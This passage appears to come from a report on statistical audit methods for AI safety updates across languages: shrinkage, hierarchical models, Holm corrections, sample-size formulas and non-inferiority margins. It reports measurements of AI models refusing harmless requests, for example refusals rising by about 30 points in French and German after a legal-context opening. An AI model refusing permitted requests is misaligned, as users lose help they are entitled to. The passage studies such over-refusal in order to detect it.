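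In a real trial, the true effect in each subgroup is unknown. GALLIUM compared two treatments in 1,202 lymphoma patients and found a clear benefit for the newer one, with a hazard ratio of 0.66. Among low-risk patients the ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, but only 40 of them had relapsed or died and the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. For this subgroup, the shrinkage methods that Wolbers and colleagues tried gave estimates between 0.68 and 0.89, all of which suggest benefit, though of different sizes. The low-risk result may have been chance, since the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.14, but a doctor treating low-risk patients would want to see the raw estimate too.

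### Shrinking toward similar languages

An auditor can respond to the objection by shrinking each language's estimate toward the estimates for similar languages. If an update does harm in several related languages, the result for each one strengthens the evidence of harm in the others. This works only if the auditor knows which similarities matter.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, looked for such similarities in accuracy scores. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering up to 63 languages, then fitted three hierarchical statistical models in stages. The first gave each language its own effect. The second added the language's script, family, resources and distance from English. The third added two features that depend on the model being tested, along with interactions between models, languages and benchmarks. These are stages of analysis, not training,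 so the study doesn't show how an update changes the gaps.

In the first stage, the language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 points on tests of understanding and 8.8 points on tests of reasoning. The language features added in the second stage accounted for 79% of that variance for understanding and 92% for reasoning. The best single predictor, added in the third stage, was how closely the model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English.

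If features explained 79% of the between-group variance in the eight-group example, the remaining variance would be 2.4 and the weight would fall to 0.21. Group A's estimate would then depend mostly on its relatives:

- If similar languages predict a rise of 6 points, A's estimate is 6 + 0.21 × 3 = +6.6.
- If they predict a rise of 1 point, it is 1 + 0.21 × 8 = +2.7.

The method therefore reveals harm that languages share and hides harm that only one of them suffers, more thoroughly than ordinary shrinkage does.

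Harm from safety training may well be hard to predict from what groups have in common. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that particular models were about 5 points better or worse in particular languages, and none of the features explained why. In the RefusEU experiment, safety training in English transferred better to Czech than training in Polish, a related language, so language family may be a poor guide to refusals. When Fogliato and colleagues removed the topic descriptions from their regression, its accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that similarity between topics had contributed little.

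### Heavy-tailed priors

Ordinary shrinkage assumes the true effects follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. An auditor who thinks that most groups respond alike but a few respond very differently can use a distribution with heavier tails. A common choice is the horseshoe prior, which pulls small deviations almost to zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged.

In simulated trials, Wolbers and colleagues used the horseshoe in models that covered all 25 subgroups at once, and its intervals contained the true value for the failing subgroup 73% to 81% of the time. Models that covered one patient characteristic at a time, with a normal prior, did better, at 82% to 93%. But in the models that covered all subgroups at once, a normal prior did worse than the horseshoe, so the horseshoe's heavy tails seem to have helped.

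A heavy-tailed prior can't prevent strong shrinkage in a very small group, because it reduces shrinkage only for deviations that are large relative to the standard error. With 50 prompts, a result of +9 is only 1.25 standard errors above the average of +1.5. Results like that are common by chance, so one wouldn't be clear evidence of harm under any reasonable prior.

### Reporting both values

The simplest response is to publish the raw and shrunken values side by side. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for charts of subgroup effects in trial reports, as does the 2026 comparison.

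The simulated trials suggest which value to use. Without shrinkage, the 95% intervals were accurate for the failing subgroup, which the researchers knew in advance, but contained the true value only 81% of the time for whichever subgroup looked worst. So the raw interval for Hausa is the fairer summary if an auditor registered a special interest in Hausa before the test, but the shrunken estimate is the better guess if Hausa drew attention only because it topped the table. More prompts in Hausa would bring the two values closer together.

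### Do hierarchical models replace corrections?

Gelman and colleagues argue that an analyst with a good hierarchical model seldom needs corrections such as Holm's or Benjamini-Hochberg's. Those corrections guard against finding a difference where there is exactly none, but the researchers think a difference of exactly zero is rarely realistic. They worry more about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong, and they blame these errors on analyzing each group without using information from the others.

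A hierarchical model automatically makes comparisons more cautious. When two groups have the same standard error, shrinkage multiplies the difference between them by w but the standard error of that difference by only √w. The z for the comparison is therefore multiplied by √w, which lowers it from 3.5 to 2.6 for groups A and H. If groups hardly differ, w is near zero and almost no comparison is significant. If they differ a lot, w is near one and the model changes little. A Bonferroni correction is equally strict in both cases.

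A study of coaching for a college entrance exam in eight schools illustrates shrinkage. The largest raw effect was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and a hierarchical model reduced this estimate to 11. A follow-up simulation generated 1,000 similar studies in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools.

| | Separate estimates | Hierarchical model |
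|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right sign | 63% | 89% |

The hierarchical model made far fewer mistakes, but it also found far fewer differences between schools. Separate estimates correctly identified the better school in about 4.4% of comparisons (63% of 7%), and the hierarchical model in about 0.4%. The simulation favored the hierarchical model because the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Gelman and colleagues accept that correcting for multiple comparisons may be reasonable when the true differences are practically zero. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which was one of about 20 comparisons the researcher could have made.

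Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by how often it would be right in repeated studies, reply that the guarantee holds only on average across groups, not for each group. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) shows that such intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time on average, but can do so much less often for unusual groups, such as students with low ability or counties with high radon levels. It notes that these are probably the groups of most concern. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) offers intervals that keep their average accuracy even if the true effects don't follow a normal distribution. But that is still an average over groups, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for any particular language.

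Shrinkage is more useful for estimating effect sizes and deciding which groups to retest than for publicly naming a language as harmed, which still requires a family-wise correction. A hierarchical model also doesn't replace preregistration because, like a Holm correction, it accounts only for the comparisons included in it.

### Current use in AI evaluation

Two government bodies now recommend hierarchical or mixed models for testing AI systems, though mainly for measuring ability. One is the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers describe a method and free software in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They designed the software for tests that are too expensive to repeat often, including those with fewer than 20 results per group. It can represent repeated answers within questions, questions within topics, and topics within broader fields.

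An example from HiBayES shows why the choice of average matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two scores. In an audit with thousands of English prompts and 50 in each other language, a simple average would be little more than the English result, and shrinking toward it would make every language's estimate look like the English one.

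Auditors should check the paper's settings before using them. The prior in this example assumes that the fields differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 1 percentage point when rates are near 10%. With thousands of questions, the data outweigh this assumption, but with 50 prompts per language they often wouldn't. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that HiBayES can add bias when data are scarce.

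Luettgau and colleagues declare two results equivalent when the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one, which is riskier still. Suppose a model refuses 10% of 2,000 harmless English prompts, with an interval of about 9% to 11%, and 14% of 50 Hausa prompts, with an interval of about 7% to 26%. The two rates would count as equivalent under this rule, although the true Hausa rate could be twice the English one. As with certificates based on a nonsignificant result, a group passes more easily when the auditor has less data on it. Testing the difference against a tolerance avoids this problem.

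The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. The guidance distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. An audit needs the second figure, since users won't send the auditor's exact prompts.

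NIST researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual, and analyzed the results with mixed models. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the language models scored about 83% on average, but on one set they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more from question to question. An auditor can use this information to plan the next test. If most of the variation in a language is between prompts, repeating the same prompts will help little, and the money is better spent on writing new ones.

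## An audit plan assembled from the cases

The eight main cases come from very different fields, and none of them used every safeguard that an audit of an alignment update needs.

| Case | Comparison | Before and after? | Groups | Main threat to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS-2 | Aspirin and placebo | Random assignment instead | 12 star signs | Investigators picked out the worst results |
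| Ryan and colleagues | Models at successive stages of training | Yes | 3 English dialects | Base models scored too low to reveal a gap |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Four sets of safety data | Yes | 12 languages | One training run per condition |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Six finished models | No | 3 languages | Poor comprehension can look like safety |
| Haq and Saldías | Stated identity and dialect | No | 6 user profiles | Dialect prompts also lacked a biography |
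| Xie and colleagues | Old and new versions of an app | Random assignment instead | 30 simulated groups | Many tests at once |
| Thomas and colleagues | The same prompts on successive models | No | None | Chance alone often crossed the threshold |
| Fukui | A model with and without a safety instruction | Yes, but for a prompt | 16 languages | Sorting languages by result, then testing on the same data |

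In all eight cases, a pattern can have a different cause from the one a reader would first suppose. The cases differ most in what they can establish about causes. Researchers can attribute a change to a treatment when they assign it at random, as in the aspirin trial and the app experiments, or when they test the same model with and without it. Anyanwu and colleagues tested only finished models, as did Haq and Saldías, so both studies found gaps without learning whether safety training had caused them. Only two studies, one by Ryan and colleagues and the other by Krasnodębska and colleagues, measured what fine-tuning did to different groups. Each leaves a large gap that a better audit could fill. The first gives no test of the differences between dialects, and the second can't separate the effect of the data from chance variation between training runs.

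### The plan in order

Suppose a developer has trained an update mainly on English safety data, and an auditor plans to test it in 12 languages.

1. Choose the measures and the scale. The main measures are false refusals and unsafe answers, both in percentage points, with a separate check of comprehension.
2. Name a few primary languages and predict a direction for each. The auditor might choose Slovenian, Slovak and Lithuanian, where English-only training left Llama 3.1 70B with many unsafe answers, and predict a smaller improvement than in English.
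3. Check the judge model against human labels in every language.
4. Put the unchanged model through the whole audit twice.
5. Register the plan.
6. Test whether the update's effect differs among the 12 languages at all.
7. Test the named languages, with a Holm correction.
8. Report raw and shrunken estimates for all 12 languages.
9. Repeat any surprising result on fresh prompts or on the next release.

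Steps 1 to 4 do not use answers from the updated model, so the auditor can fix mistakes in them without knowing which conclusion a fix would favor. The judge check comes before the repeated run because the repeated run uses the judge. The repeated run shows how many prompts change outcome when the model has not changed, which helps the auditor decide how many prompts to register.

A small version of this check takes little work. For *norregel* (2026), a test of how well language models know the figures in Norwegian law, researchers repeated 100 fixed questions with each model that had only one main run. They also show how to document the order of events, by publishing their plan, questions and code for a second round of tests at 13:53:28 on October 17, 2026, 79 seconds before they started the pilot.

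The registration should include the code that scores the answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answers to math problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. The registration should also reserve human labels for the updated model's answers, since step 3 can check the judge only on the old model's answers.

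Once the plan is public, the auditor collects the new answers. The auditor first tests for any difference among the languages, because this test doesn't depend on which language happens to look worst. If there is little evidence of a difference, readers should be slow to believe that one language did worse than another. The auditor should still run the tests of the named languages, because an overall test can easily miss harm to a single language. These tests should be two-sided, since an effect opposite to the prediction would matter just as much to users.

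The estimates for all 12 languages come later because they are meant to help find problems, not to announce them. Xie and colleagues describe how analysts at Snap traced a decline in one measure to the people who viewed the most snaps, and found a performance fault. Similarly, an auditor who notices an unexpected rise in Latvian should write new Latvian prompts and give them to both versions of the model, since testing only the next release can't show what this update did.

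The plan tests one particular update, so it requires repeated training runs only if the auditor wants to blame the training method and not just the model it produced.

### How many prompts

The auditor can score each prompt +1 if the update introduced a harm, −1 if it removed one and 0 if nothing changed. If a share c of the prompts change outcome, the variance of these scores is about c, as long as the average change is small. The difference between the effects in two languages, with n separate prompts in each, then has a standard error of √(2c/n). Miller gives a general sample-size formula, which in this case becomes

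n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2c / D²,

where D is the difference the auditor wants to detect, z₁ is the threshold for significance and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection.

Suppose 18% of prompts change outcome and the auditor wants to detect a 5-point difference. For a single test, z₁ is 1.96, so

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.18 / 0.05² ≈ 1,130 prompts per language.

Testing whether each of two harms changed in each of three named languages, and whether it changed more than in English, takes 12 tests. A Bonferroni correction, which sets the same threshold as the first step of Holm's method, raises z₁ to 2.87 and n to about 1,980.

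| Difference to detect (points) | One test | 12 tests | 12 tests, same prompts in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,140 | 5,500 | 3,960 |
| 5 | 1,130 | 1,980 | 1,420 |
| 10 | 280 | 490 | 360 |

The 18% figure is fairly cautious for a modest update. It's what we would expect if a model refused 10% of prompts both before and after the update, with the two sets of refusals unrelated. The 3-point standard errors in the eight-group example are also based on it. Singh found a similar share, 17.7%, when comparing two compressed copies of one model on math problems, but the median over 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals was 12%. At 12%, the auditor would need about 750 prompts for one test and 1,320 for 12. An update that transforms a model's behavior will change the outcome on far more prompts, but its effects will usually be larger too.

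Only English and the three named languages need the full 1,980 prompts each. With 500 in each of the other eight, testing both harms on both versions takes about 48,000 answers, compared with about 95,000 if all 12 languages had 1,980. These counts assume correct labels. If the judge for a language is as inaccurate as the one in the earlier Yoruba example, the auditor would need nearly three times as many prompts in that language, or more human labels.

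Asking for several answers to each prompt can partly make up for a shortage of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points when each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. The extra answers reduce only the variation that comes from randomness in the answers. Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero just to make the results steadier. That would test a setting that users may not have, and in a simple true-or-false example it triples the remaining variance between questions.

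### Using the same prompts in every language

Giving every language translations of the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts the auditor needs. An update that makes a model refuse a question about kitchen knives in English may well do the same in Slovak. If the changes in two languages have a correlation of r, the difference between the two effects has a variance of 2c(1 − r)/n, which falls as r rises.

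The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.28, the value implied by Miller's result for math problems in ten languages, where the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Changes in refusals may be less correlated than math scores, and an auditor who assumes too high a correlation will use too few prompts. If two earlier versions of the model are available, the auditor can measure the correlation on those.

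Shared prompts have the opposite effect on the average over all languages. With 12 languages and a correlation of 0.28, the standard error of the average is √(1 + 11 × 0.28), or about 2.0, times what it would be if the answers were independent. The 17,000 answers to 1,420 prompts in 12 languages give about as precise an average as answers to 4,200 unrelated prompts would. The analysis should treat each prompt and its translations as one cluster. To estimate the average more precisely, the auditor should write new prompts rather than translate the old ones into more languages.

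Shared prompts also affect the test for any difference among languages. Cochran's Q assumes independent groups, and with 12 such groups it averages 11 when the update has the same effect everywhere. When results are correlated at 0.28 across languages, Q averages only about 7.9, so the usual threshold is too strict and the test will miss real differences. To find the right threshold, the auditor can shuffle the 12 results for each prompt among the languages, recalculate Q, and repeat thousands of times.

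Some audits draw their prompts from real traffic instead, so the size of each group varies by chance. This variation caused the extra false alarms in the simulation by Luschei and Brannath. One of their remedies is to redraw both the group sizes and the results in each simulation of what chance could produce.

Translated prompts can miss harms specific to one place. A reasonable compromise is to use translated prompts to compare languages and add locally written ones in the named languages. The auditor can compare results on the local prompts before and after the update, but should not attribute differences in results between a Slovak set and a Lithuanian set to language alone.

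### Why "no significant harm" does not show safety

Suppose an update raises false refusals by 5 points in a language for which the auditor has only 100 prompts. If the update changes the outcome on 18% of prompts, the standard error is 4.2 points, and about 78% of such audits would find no significant change. Reporting "no significant harm" in those audits would be accurate but misleading, because false refusals did increase.

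To conclude that an update is safe for a group, the auditor needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening the auditor will accept in that group, fixed in advance. The auditor can rule out harm beyond a margin M if

d_g + 1.96 × SE_g < M,

where d_g is the measured change in the group and SE_g its standard error. A small test now counts against the update, because a large standard error makes this condition harder to meet.

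Singh applies a similar idea to compressed models. Developers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely to cut running costs, and often describe the result as practically equivalent to the original. Singh examined 16 such claims and found that none stated a margin in advance. Ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible". Test size was a lesser problem, since only one of the 11 claims Singh could assess rested on too few questions for a margin of 2 points.

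That count had been four in an earlier version, which stayed public for ten days. Singh had first treated the largest difference each developer reported as that developer's margin, but withdrew this reading because a measured result is not a standard set beforehand. Auditors can avoid this problem by registering a single number as the margin for each harm.

Singh's method tests whether the difference between two models is smaller than the margin in both directions. Singh calculates that a typical comparison with a 2-point margin needs 1,855 questions for an 80% chance of success. With that many questions, however, two truly equal models would pass only 60% of the time, because the measured difference can fall too far from zero on either side. An 80% chance would take about 2,570 questions. Singh's formula is correct for a one-sided test, which is what an auditor needs when only a worsening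 matters.

About 71% of Singh's 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original were inconclusive. They showed neither a significant difference nor that the two models were within 2 points of each other. The compressed model was significantly different in 390 comparisons and demonstrably within 2 points in 121. Eleven comparisons were in both groups, since a difference can be real but small.

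The table applies this reasoning to an audit with a margin of 3 points.

| 95% interval for the change in harm | Example (points) | Conclusion | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely above the margin | +4 to +10 | Harm shown | Fix the update before using it in this language |
| Entirely below the margin | −2 to +2 | Harm beyond the margin excluded | Accept the update for this measure |
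| Includes the margin but not zero | +1 to +8 | Undecided: some harm, perhaps too much | Test more prompts and look for the cause |
| Includes both the margin and zero | −3 to +7 | Undecided | Test more prompts and make no claim of safety |

An interval from +0.5 to +2.5 would belong in the second row, even though the rise is statistically significant. Every update has small effects, and a large enough test will detect them, so a rule that rejected every significant rise would mainly reject the updates that were tested most thoroughly. Some people would still object to accepting any known harm.

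If 18% of prompts change outcome and the update has no average effect, an auditor needs about 1,570 prompts for an 80% chance of excluding a 3-point rise. If the true rise is 1 point, the auditor needs about 3,530. Whether testing 12 languages requires a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the decision. An auditor who certifies whichever languages pass needs one, which raises the requirement from 1,570 to about 2,750 prompts per language. If the developer will release the update only when all 12 pass, no correction is necessary, because a harmful update could be released only if the harmed language passed its own test by mistake. But 12 independent tests that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 7% of the time. For an 80% chance that all 12 pass, the auditor would need about 3,280 prompts per language.

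The margin should depend on how common and how serious the harm is. A rise of 3 points may be tolerable when a model already refuses 10% of harmless questions. But if the model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests about weapons, the same margin would allow that rate to quadruple. Native speakers who use the model should help choose the margin, since they are the ones affected.

Increases within the margin can also add up over successive updates. With a 3-point margin, four updates could each pass while raising the false refusal rate in Slovak by 2 points, for a total increase of 8 points. The auditor can catch this by also comparing every update with one fixed older version.

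An unchanged rate can also hide changes in individual answers. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An auditor should report how many refusals are new and how many have disappeared in each language. Users are worse off if the new refusals are mostly about medicine and the lost ones mostly about films, even though the refusal rate is the same.

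### Current practice

Some researchers already use parts of this plan. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless but risky-sounding prompts with and without an opening that mentions a supreme court. It compares the two answers to each prompt and applies a Holm correction. Refusals rose significantly for three of the four models in both French and German. Those tests don't show whether the effect was larger in one language, but the published rates allow a rough comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose by 29.6 points in French and 36.0 in German. The 6.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 if we treat all the answers as independent, so the opening probably had a larger effect in German.

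Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards when it is released. Yong and colleagues found that few of these cards mentioned multilingual safety testing in 2025. Summaries in recent cards tend to describe overall performance. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for example, says that the model's rate of refusing harmless requests is among the lowest of any recent model. Even with a low average, the rate could still have risen sharply in one language after fine-tuning. To check this, a reader needs the rate before and after fine-tuning in each language, the number of prompts, an uncertainty interval for the change, and the judge's accuracy in that language.

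The cards also show that "the model" can mean several things. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives standing safety instructions, than through the API without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, with Fable having extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If these safeguards blocked more harmless biology questions in Thai than in English, an audit of Mythos would not detect the difference.

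For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Its July 2026 brief covers only advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but much of its advice would suit any audit across languages. The Forum asks developers to report results by language, dialect or script, by type of harm and by method of attack, and to include disagreements between raters, instead of a single overall score.

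Following this advice would reveal problems that averages hide, but it would also produce many comparisons. Testing twelve languages, five types of harm and three attack methods gives 180 results, and about nine of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance if an update changed nothing. The brief does not discuss corrections for this, confidence intervals or comparisons with the previous version of a model.

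It also proposes tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages and only a minimum level of safety testing for many low-resource ones. Nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so some division like this is unavoidable. Most languages in the lowest tier will probably remain undecided, and developers should report them as such, not as passes.

The brief favors replacing test prompts regularly, because models may learn them from their training data. In a before-and-after audit, the auditor must then give the new prompts to the old model as well, or a change in the prompts will look like an effect of the update. The brief also favors keeping dangerous prompts secret. A developer can do this and still release the result for every question, as Singh asks, by publishing a code number and an outcome for each prompt without its text.

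Governments and companies have shown some interest in the problem. According to the brief, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognize a need for better multilingual abilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages. New tests would help auditors a great deal, but auditors can't tell what an update changed if developers run the tests only on their newest model.

### What outside auditors need

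Above all, outside auditors need the model as it was before the update. Ryan and colleagues could not separate the two stages of training for Llama 2 Chat because Meta had not released the version between them. Auditors can keep a copy of any model they can download, but for other models the developer decides how long the old version stays available.

Auditors also need:

- a fixed name for each version, so that the model doesn't change during the audit
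- notice of when the new version will replace the old one
- a description of the standing instructions and filters around each version, and of any changes to them
- permission to send harmful test prompts, and a usage limit that allows tens of thousands of answers
- where possible, the probabilities the model assigns to its next words

Using probabilities instead of sampled answers removes the randomness of sampling. In one of Miller's examples, where a model answers with a single word or symbol, this reduces the variance by two-thirds. Probabilities also help with floor effects like the one in the dialect study.

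Developers may have good reasons to withdraw an old version. Running it costs money, and it may have the flaw that the update was meant to fix. They could still give a few approved auditors access for several months, which would be enough for the registered test and one round of follow-up.

Without such an arrangement, an auditor can give a fixed set of prompts to every version while it is available and store the answers. The auditor can later compare answers from before and after a change, and people can label both sets at the same time. But if the results reveal an unexpected problem in Latvian, the auditor can't ask the old model new Latvian questions.
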